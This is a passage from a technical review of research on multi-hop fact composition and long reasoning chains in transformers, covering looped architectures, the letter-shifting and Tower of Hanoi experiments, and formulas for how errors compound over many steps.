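| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

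Longer chains need more layers because the model looks up the bridge entities one after another, each in a later layer than the last. In the 12-layer model, changing the first bridge entity had its strongest effect at layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3.

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops, in a model with numerical precision p, width d and H attention heads:

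L ≥ k ÷ (8 × p × d × H)

For a model of GPT-2's size with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the bound would not require a second layer until the chain had over a million hops. The bound also assumes that the model's attention pattern is the same no matter which person the question names. The experiment therefore supports the claim that depth matters at three or four hops much better than the theorem does.

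Five layers were enough for 95% accuracy on four hops, so a frontier model with dozens of layers should have enough for four lookups. But looking up a natural fact may take more layers, because Biran and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B the answer became readable about seven layers after the bridge entity. When a frontier model fails at four hops, the cause may be too few layers or too little training on such chains.

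Yao and colleagues tested their model on new combinations of facts that had already appeared in other combinations during training. In Wang and colleagues' study, training on more combinations did not help the model combine facts that had never been combined in training.

### Storing a fact once and using it twice

A looped transformer addresses the problem differently, by running the same block of layers more than once:

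state after pass r + 1 = block(state after pass r)

A model that runs a block of L layers R times passes the input through L × R layers but stores the weights for only L. In the question about Russ, the first pass produces Hay. The second pass starts again from the early layers, where Hay's birthplace was stored during training, so the model doesn't need a second copy of that fact.

Wang and colleagues (2024) made layers of their small transformer share weights. According to Venuto and Venuto, who review the experiment, this let the model combine facts it had not seen combined. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang's model as an example of a looped design that trains inefficiently.

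Zhang and colleagues ran a fuller comparison on the same kind of data. In their looped version of the eight-layer model, the top four layers reuse the weights of the bottom four. They sorted the test questions into four groups by whether each fact was uncombined or "practised", meaning it had appeared in a two-hop training example.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
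| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Uncombined | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Uncombined | about 0% | 97% |
| Uncombined | Uncombined | about 0% | 84% |

An appendix gives lower scores for the looped model, 80% in the second row and 60% in the last, but the improvement on uncombined second facts is large by either set of scores. Looping also required enough layers. A looped model with only four layers in total reached about 10% when both facts were uncombined.

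Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary model's failure to its upper layers, which learn from single facts how to output an answer but not how to look one up. To see whether looping removed this mismatch between layers, they compared two internal states that represent Hay: one at the start of the second hop, when the model has just worked out who Russ's spouse is, and one in the first layer, when it reads the word "Hay". Their similarity, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. Shared weights had led the looped model to represent a name it worked out much like a name it read.

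Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit without sharing weights, by training the upper four layers directly on all the single facts. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was uncombined, but it fell to about 6% when only the first was uncombined and was 4% when both were. A second copy of the facts evidently fixes the second hop, as Wang and colleagues' explanation implies, but adding one this way made the first hop worse.

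Zhang and colleagues also trained looped models from scratch on real Wikidata facts written in ordinary language. These models scored 62% to 66% on questions where neither fact had been combined with another during training. The training data had 7.2 two-hop examples per practised fact, whereas they cite an estimate of about 0.5 for a standard collection of real two-hop questions. To reach 7.2, they chose an unusually dense part of Wikidata, covering around 100 well-connected people. They tested only looped models on Wikidata, so the results don't show how much of the score came from looping.

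### Reuse or extra depth?

A model that runs four layers twice does as much computation as an eight-layer model, so the extra depth might explain its success. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several models on the same amount of invented data. They trained models that ran a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times, and an ordinary eight-layer transformer that matched the two-pass model's depth and computation.

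The block with one pass, which is a four-layer transformer, failed completely on uncombined facts. With two passes it learned to combine them after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes after about 2,000. The ordinary eight-layer model stayed at zero however long it trained. It had the same depth as the two-pass model and twice as many layers of weights, so the two-pass model must have gained from reusing its layers.

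Wang and colleagues found the right bridge entity at layer 5 even on questions about uncombined facts, but in Kohli and colleagues' ordinary model it became readable on those questions only from about layer 7, which left almost no layers for the second hop. The ordinary model may therefore find Hay too late and then lack Hay's birthplace in its higher layers. Looping would ease both problems.

Kohli and colleagues also trained models on much longer chains, using a graph of 200 entities and 10 relations. They added one hop at a time, only after the model had reached 95% accuracy. With eight passes, the looped model learned chains of up to 16 hops. When trained on chains of up to 12 hops, it could answer questions with up to 19, provided it made more passes at test time than in training. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of equal depth,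 and never succeeded on chains longer than those they had trained on.

Kohli and colleagues generated only about 15,000 questions for each chain length, although there are 200 × 10^16 possible 16-hop chains. That is strikingly little data compared with Yao and colleagues' figures, so training data doesn't have to grow exponentially. Looping can't be the only reason for the improvement, because the training also went from easy to hard, and deeper models without looping got past three hops with the same data.

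With more passes through the repeated layers, the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the closest wrong answer grew and then shrank, which researchers call overthinking. The best model stopped improving on longer chains after about 15 passes.

On an earlier version of the graph, models appeared to solve questions with 80 hops, but the last few relations almost determined the answer, and the models had learned to ignore most of the chain. Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the graph so that each relation pairs every entity with a different one, which makes this shortcut impossible. They warn that their models are small, that each entity and relation has its own token, and that success in this setting may not carry over to large looped language models.

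### Hay in the wrong form

Looping helps much less with uncombined facts in Fu and colleagues' version of the test. They built two graphs of 500 entities each that share relations but no entities. The model learned 5,000 single facts about each graph and trained on 10,000 two-hop questions, all about the first graph, so no entity in the second graph appeared in a two-hop training question. In Zhang and colleagues' data, by contrast, the uncombined facts involved entities that also appeared in two-hop examples.

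| | New questions, first graph | Questions about the second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | under 20% | about 0% |
| Looped transformer, two passes | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| DiscoLoop | near 100% | near 100% |

The looped model's low scores may be due to a shortage of training examples as well as the separate graphs. Fu and colleagues used two training questions per practised fact, while Zhang and colleagues and Kohli and colleagues each used about seven. A shortage would help explain why the looped model missed nearly 30% of questions even about the first graph.

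After the first pass, the looped model gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1, and the same block could recall every individual fact in one pass. But its state for the bridge entity poorly matched the list of numbers the model uses to represent that entity's token. The similarity was only 0.27 for the second graph, compared with 0.68 in Zhang and colleagues' more successful looped model.

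To test whether the mismatch caused the failures, Fu and colleagues corrected it between passes, without further training. They took the entity that the state most strongly predicted and blended its token representation into the state. Blending in 10% raised accuracy on the second graph from 8.3% to 25.9%, and blending in about half raised it to nearly 100%.

DiscoLoop builds this correction into the model. After each pass except the last, the model adds to its state an average of all token representations, weighted by how strongly the state predicts each token. This is similar to writing the predicted word and reading it back, except that no word is written. In a version of the test with English sentences, DiscoLoop scored about 95% on the second graph, while the plain looped model mostly failed.

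Balesni and colleagues suspected the same mismatch in Llama 3, between "Hay" as an answer and "Hay" as an input. Fu and colleagues' experiment provides causal evidence for it, at least in a small model. It also means that a large model could repeat its layers and still fail on facts it hasn't seen combined, if each pass outputs the bridge entity in a form that the lower layers can't use.

### Ordinary transformers with better data

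By adding placeholder versions of the single facts, Venuto and Venuto got an ordinary transformer, without looping, to combine facts it had not combined in training. But their graph was easier than Zhang and colleagues', with 200 entities instead of 2,000. All 20 relations applied to every entity, and the training data included 12.6 two-hop examples per practised fact.

The method also depended on covering every fact. When Venuto and Venuto used the placeholder version for only some of the uncombined facts, the model succeeded on only part of the test, and it failed completely on the graph of 2,000 entities. Using Lin and colleagues' technique, they also trained the model to repeat names without giving it any two-hop examples, and accuracy stayed at zero.

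The small-model evidence therefore supports the claim that looping makes it much easier for a model to use a fact as a second hop when training presents that fact only on its own. An ordinary transformer can also learn to do this with the right training data. Good performance on such facts does not show that a large model is looped, because its training text might explain the result equally well.

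### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the first frontier model reported to loop its layers. The evidence comes from the press and brief public statements by OpenAI staff, not from a technical paper. In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses the technique. Kahn gave a similar account in Fortune, reporting that only part of the model is looped and that this reduces the computing power each prompt requires.

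OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected to the original coverage. Kahn reports that they said the company had limited the extent of looping in Astra. This in effect confirms that the model loops to some degree, but it leaves out which layers repeat, how many passes they make and in what form the results of one pass enter the next. Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

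He said that OpenAI's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. If that includes Astra, an enormous increase in depth can't explain its abilities. Astra could still benefit from reusing layers, which doesn't require more depth. For example, a developer could replace 64 different layers with 32 layers that each run twice, and the input would still pass through 64 layers.

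In Subramani's informal test, Astra followed longer chains of recalled facts than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with the results from small models. But looping is only one possible difference between the two models. OpenAI may also have changed Astra's size, training text and later training, each of which could improve implicit reasoning. If looping lowered the cost of running the model, OpenAI could have used the savings to make it larger. Greenblatt also found large improvements between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, months before Astra's release, so something other than Astra's design was already raising scores.

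Subramani's questions were also the wrong kind for testing the prediction. In small models, looping makes the most difference for facts that training never used as a second hop. Subramani's questions relied on facts about inventors, capitals and chemical elements, and ordinary text probably uses many of these as second hops.

### Large models with and without a loop

Larger looped models exist outside OpenAI, but the published comparisons don't settle whether repeating layers removes the failure. Kohli and colleagues describe work by Saunshi and colleagues, who trained looped and unlooped models of equal depth on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The looped models leaned more towards reasoning but were worse at memorising and predicting text, as one might expect of models with fewer weights. Lu and colleagues studied Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, and found little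 evidence that it reasoned in steps internally.

Fu and colleagues trained three looped models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for plain looping. The experiment doesn't show whether looping helps large models combine facts, because it included no unlooped model for comparison and the benchmarks did not test two-hop recall.

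A direct test would train large models that are identical except for the loop. A single pair is not enough, because a looped model can't match an ordinary one in both stored weights and computation. With three models, an experimenter could separate the two:

| Model | Layers stored | Passes | Layers the input goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Looped | 32 | 2 | 64 |
| Deep | 64 | 1 | 64 |

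All three models would train on the same ordinary text in the same order, including the two groups of planted facts described earlier. If the small-model results carry over, the looped model should beat the other two on facts that appeared only on their own, with a smaller lead on facts that had served as second hops. If the deep model does as well as the looped one, extra computation is the likely cause of the improvement. If all three succeed, ordinary text already teaches large models to use uncombined facts, and the small-model failure does not carry over.

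Training one set of three models (ordinary, looped and deep) would cost around $500,000 at the price of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs, because the looped and deep models would each need about twice as much computation as the ordinary one. Ruling out luck would take several sets.

Fu and colleagues suggest an approach that takes less compute, which is to add looping to an already trained large model through further training. An experimenter could give a second copy of the model the same further training without the loop, so that both copies have the same size and original training text. However, a model that first learned without a loop might not make full use of one added later.

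## Do the failures persist when models write out their reasoning?

Most of the tests so far made models answer immediately, but frontier models usually write out their reasoning first. Greenblatt's tests of Opus 4.5 showed that writing out the reasoning removes most of the difficulty of two-hop questions. But written reasoning may have its own weaknesses. A model might produce good steps only for problems that resemble its training data, or make occasional mistakes that ruin a long chain of reasoning.

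### Shifting letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied the first possibility by training small transformers from scratch. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who trained models to add long numbers.) The tasks apply two operations to strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

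A typical question gives the model a four-letter string and two operations to apply to it. The model writes the result of the first operation, then its final answer. For example, if both operations rotate each letter 13 places through the alphabet, the model should turn HUSP into UHFC and then answer HUSP, because the second rotation returns every letter to where it started.

Zhao and colleagues changed the task, length and format of the test questions. To change the task, they varied which operations had appeared in the model's training data. The table shows how often the model got both the written step and the answer right.

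| Test questions | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| Pair that includes one new operation | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% |

The second row is the most surprising. For example, one model trained on rotate-rotate, rotate-move and move-rotate, then had to answer move-move questions. It always wrote the first step correctly but almost never gave the right answer. Another model, trained only on rotate-move, had to rotate HUSP twice. It wrote UHFC, then moved the first letter to the end and answered HFCU.

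Even the 0.01% seems to be luck. Zhao and colleagues traced it to strings such as ANAN, for which rotating the letters and moving them give the same result. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or about 0.006%.

Right answers could also be misleading. When a model trained on rotate-move was tested on move-rotate, all its answers were right but all its written steps were wrong. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could follow the order it had learned and still reach the right string. When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation whose order does matter, models trained on one order got nothing right in the other.

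Layer order can't explain these failures, because the model has already written the intermediate string and only has to apply one operation to it. The training data is a likelier cause. Two operations allow only four pairs, and the model saw three at most, so it could do well by memorising each pair as a template. Fine-tuning on a share of about 0.015% of examples of the missing kind quickly fixed the failures.

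Changing the length had a similar effect. Models trained on four-letter strings got nothing right with two, three, five or six letters, and one model answered a five-letter question with four letters. Models also failed when the number of operations differed from the number in training. Results improved when Zhao and colleagues varied the effective length of the training text, so part of the problem was that the models had seen only one length.

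The change of format consisted of inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as more tokens changed, and insertions reduced it most. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model can't rotate a letter that a meaningless token has replaced.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the pattern:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + sampling term

B is the largest possible error on one question. Δ measures how much the test questions differ from the training questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem only sets an upper limit on error, so a large Δ allows failure but does not imply it. If the test uses only pairs of operations that never appeared in training, the two sets of questions do not overlap and Δ is 1. The limit is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so any model would satisfy it, including a perfect one.

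### Is a model with 600,000 parameters too small?

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke doubts that such an experiment can show anything about large reasoning models, partly because the model tested has only about 600,000 parameters. He regards reasoning as an emergent ability and argues that nobody could have built a reasoning model even on GPT-3.5.

He also objects that shifting letters is computation rather than reasoning, because the model only has to follow a fixed procedure. Real reasoning models try an approach, notice a problem and try another, often after writing a word such as "wait", and the letter tasks give them no opportunity to do that. Finally, he complains that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner instead of with people, who also do badly on unfamiliar problems.

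The revised paper doesn't mention Goedecke, but it contains the best available reply on model size. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch. The larger ones learned faster and did better on familiar questions, but they failed in the same way on unfamiliar ones. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two released models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter tasks.

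| Test questions | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One or both operations new | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise added to the question | 32% | 10% |

Qwen3 14B is over 20,000 times as large as the model Goedecke criticised, so extra parameters alone do not remove the failure. However, the test differed from ordinary use because both released models needed special training to answer the questions. They had not learned what the codes for the operations meant, and gave random answers until Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples counting repeats, all in one rigid format.

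After so much narrow training, a model may reproduce the format it was trained on regardless of the question. Balesni and colleagues' work on invented couples raised a similar concern about fine-tuning. A fairer test would describe the operations in plain English and let the original model reason as it normally does.

The added experiments do not address Goedecke's objection that the tasks are mere computation, because the models still only shift letters. The missing comparison with people is relevant to judging whether "mirage" is a fair word, but not to predicting when a model will fail.

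### Fifty coin flips

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, tested four released open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, giving them worked examples in the prompt but not fine-tuning them on the tasks. Each of the seven tasks can be made longer without requiring any new skill. In one, a coin starts heads up, the prompt lists up to 50 people who each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to work out which side ends up on top.

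For Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against length on three tasks, and it fell sharply as the number of steps rose. These are the scores on five of the tasks at great length:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a coin past 50 people | 46% | 51% | 71% | 99% |
| Multiply a three-digit number by a six-digit one | 40% | 8% | 0% | 25% |
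| Join the last letters of 10 words | 2% | 21% | 59% | 53% |
| Add and subtract 50 numbers | 41% | 1% | 25% | 93% |
| Count which of 20 students are busy at a given time | 2% | 1% | 0% | 98% |

A guess about the coin would be right half the time, so the first two scores in the top row are no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues attribute these failures to chains longer than those in training. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check how many 50-step problems these models had already seen. Models of this size also don't always fail on long chains. Qwen3 is only slightly larger than Qwen2.5, but it scores 98% on the student task even without its long reasoning mode, while Qwen2.5 scores 2%. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning made the difference, though Qwen3 did worse at multiplication.

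One or two types of error caused most of the failures in long reasoning chains and became more common as the chains grew, while the other types stayed roughly constant. On the 50-person coin task, 78.6% of Qwen2.5's errors came from writing the wrong person's name. The model was losing its place in the list, and seldom misjudged what a flip does to a coin.

Li and colleagues then looked inside the models at these points. Each attention layer contains many heads, which bring in different information from earlier in the text. Some heads in the later layers produce the answer, and in Qwen2.5 these carried both the right token and the wrong one. In two of them, the wrong token ranked higher on average (between second and third) than the right one (between fourth and fifth). Certain heads in the earlier layers pushed the model towards the wrong token.

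To test this, the researchers switched off single heads by setting their output to zero. On ten examples that Qwen2.5 had got wrong, switching off any one of several heads raised the probability of the right token by about 0.6. On two of the tasks, they used a larger sample of 100 wrong and 300 right predictions, and switching off a head corrected many of the errors while leaving most of the right predictions unchanged.

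They turned this into an automatic correction method. When the model is unusually uncertain about its next token, a small second model picks which heads to switch off. This raised Qwen2.5's average score on the seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%. Even when the researchers gave the method the exact location of each error, the score reached only 61.3%. They hypothesize that longer chains strengthen the competition between heads.

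This cause differs from the one Wang and colleagues found in small transformers, whose upper layers had no copy of the second fact. In Li and colleagues' tasks, the prompt and the model's own writing contain everything it needs, and when it picks a wrong token, the right one is often among its leading candidates. Small and larger models both do worse on longer chains, but not necessarily for the same reason.

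### Disks, checkers and a boat

The best-known test of this kind used reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested leading models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They chose four puzzles that get harder with more pieces. In Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

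Shojaee and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached that size, although they were well below their output limit, and they still failed when the prompt gave them the solution method. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, so a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate as high as 11%.

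Critics questioned whether the models had room to answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, after correcting an earlier slip that had put it at 5. The objection then depends on how often the model writes out the list of moves. For M moves, the totals are:

list written once: 10 × M tokens

list repeated after every move: 5 × M × (M + 1) tokens

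The models had a budget of about 64,000 tokens. Repeating the list of moves at every step takes 81,280 tokens for seven disks, which exceeds the budget. Writing the list once takes only 2,550 tokens for eight disks, and the budget is enough for up to 12 disks.

According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), performance in the Apple study broke down beyond about eight disks, so the output limit explains the failures only if the models kept repeating the list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and concluded that the output limit was not the main obstacle, because no response reached it.

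The second complaint is harder to answer. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out that some starting positions had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for the larger versions, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. Failures on those versions don't measure reasoning, but this problem doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

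The dispute was still open in mid-2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who calls the Apple results wrong and blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", but the article gives no test results to support this claim.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University instead thinks the Apple study exposed a limit on how many steps a model can follow. In his view, newer models have moved that limit, unevenly, without learning the underlying procedure. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that negative results, especially for smaller open models, may not hold for the newest commercial systems. Running the original puzzles on current models, without the unsolvable ones, would test Bubeck's claim directly.

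### How small errors add up

A sudden drop to zero need not mean that a model has stopped reasoning. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and one error ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step and 100 steps, this gives:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the model notices and corrects half its errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%:

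0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model's error rate per move stays the same, each extra disk therefore roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle. A model that solves seven disks half the time would solve eight disks 25% of the time, nine disks 6% and ten disks 0.4%. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, that looks like a collapse, even though the model is no more likely to get any single move wrong.

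Small differences in accuracy per number produce large differences in the score. If each model's errors were independent, Qwen3's 93% on adding and subtracting 50 numbers would correspond to about 99.8% accuracy per number, and Phi-3's 1% to about 91%.

Real errors don't seem to be independent, though. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts. The models could write out their reasoning. The formula that assumes independent errors did not fit the results well.

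Raju and Netrapalli propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For a task of length c and q = 2, it reduces to:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

The table compares the two formulas for a model that succeeds half the time at 100 steps.

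| Steps | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

The second formula predicts that the model is almost perfect on short tasks and then gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. Raju and Netrapalli offer this as an alternative to the idea that reasoning itself collapses. The formula matched most of their data well but failed completely on one task, and a version with uncorrelated noise fitted about as well. One of the two works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.

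The estimate of Astra's ability without written steps gave the length of task it completes half the time. That length is a poor guide to how long a task a model can complete reliably, partly because the answer depends on the formula used. For 80% reliability, the model in the table must stay below about 32 steps if errors are independent, but below 66 with the other formula. For 99% reliability, the limits are 1 step and 39 steps. Real tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty, so a model might always complete some and never complete others.

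Both formulas treat every step as necessary, which is not always true of written reasoning. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had almost no effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered accuracy. He and colleagues found large losses when they erased all the written steps, so models seem to depend on some of them. But an error in a step the model never uses doesn't affect the answer, so counting every line of a chain of thought would exaggerate the risk.

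Models can also solve difficult mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning without outside tools. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question, in one attempt. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model used reasoning alone, without software to check its proof. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, so outsiders can't count the steps or see how often it corrected itself. Nor can they estimate a success rate from one success. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only write out steps that closely match their training text.

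### Tools, checks and retries

Companies often surround a model with other software. Kambhampati gives this as one straightforward reason why current systems work, and Quanta Magazine mentions Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which uses a program called Lean to check proofs. Suppose a checker catches a share k of the model's errors and the model then corrects them. With an error rate e per step, the chance of completing n steps becomes:

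(1 − e × (1 − k))ⁿ

| Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps, with a 1% error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

The model is the same in every row, so a failure on unaided steps doesn't predict that the whole system will fail. Nor does a system's success refute a finding about unaided steps. A system that succeeds 90% of the time might contain a model with a 1% error rate and a checker that catches nine errors in ten, or a model with a 0.1% error rate and no checker. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

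Retries have a similar effect. If a model completes a task 37% of the time, five independent attempts have about a 90% chance of including at least one success, which the user can find with a reliable test. Without such a test, the user can't be sure which of the five answers to choose. Programs and formal proofs are easy to test, but legal arguments and forecasts usually aren't, so the model's unaided error rate matters more for those.

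On Tower of Hanoi, the design of a system can greatly change the result. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves, so a model without any checks would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that, according to the title, completed a task of this length without a mistake. The paper also notes that an error rate of one in 1,000 would look excellent on an ordinary benchmark but make failure inevitable over thousands of steps.

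One way to reduce errors is to stop the model from reading its own earlier work. *LEAD* (2026) compares two ways of solving Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers. In the first, the model writes its whole solution in one continuous text. In the second, each request gives the model the rules, the solution method and the current position, and the model returns one move and the new position. The model then can't be confused by earlier mistakes or lose its place in a long list, as Qwen2.5 did with the coin. But software has to track the position and decide when to ask for the next move.

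Another approach is to ask for each move several times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, a majority of three attempts reduces a 1% error rate to about 0.03% and raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 97%. Voting may help less than this in practice, because Li and colleagues found that their models' errors clustered in a few types. If a model tends to make the same mistake at the same point, asking again will often produce the same wrong answer.

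For simple procedures, the model can also avoid the steps by using a tool. Raju and Netrapalli note that a language model can easily write a program that solves their tasks. Similarly, a model that fails to multiply two long numbers in writing could pass them to a calculator and be right every time. That is enough for users who only need the product, but anyone testing whether a small transformer's failure carries over to a large one must turn off the calculator first.
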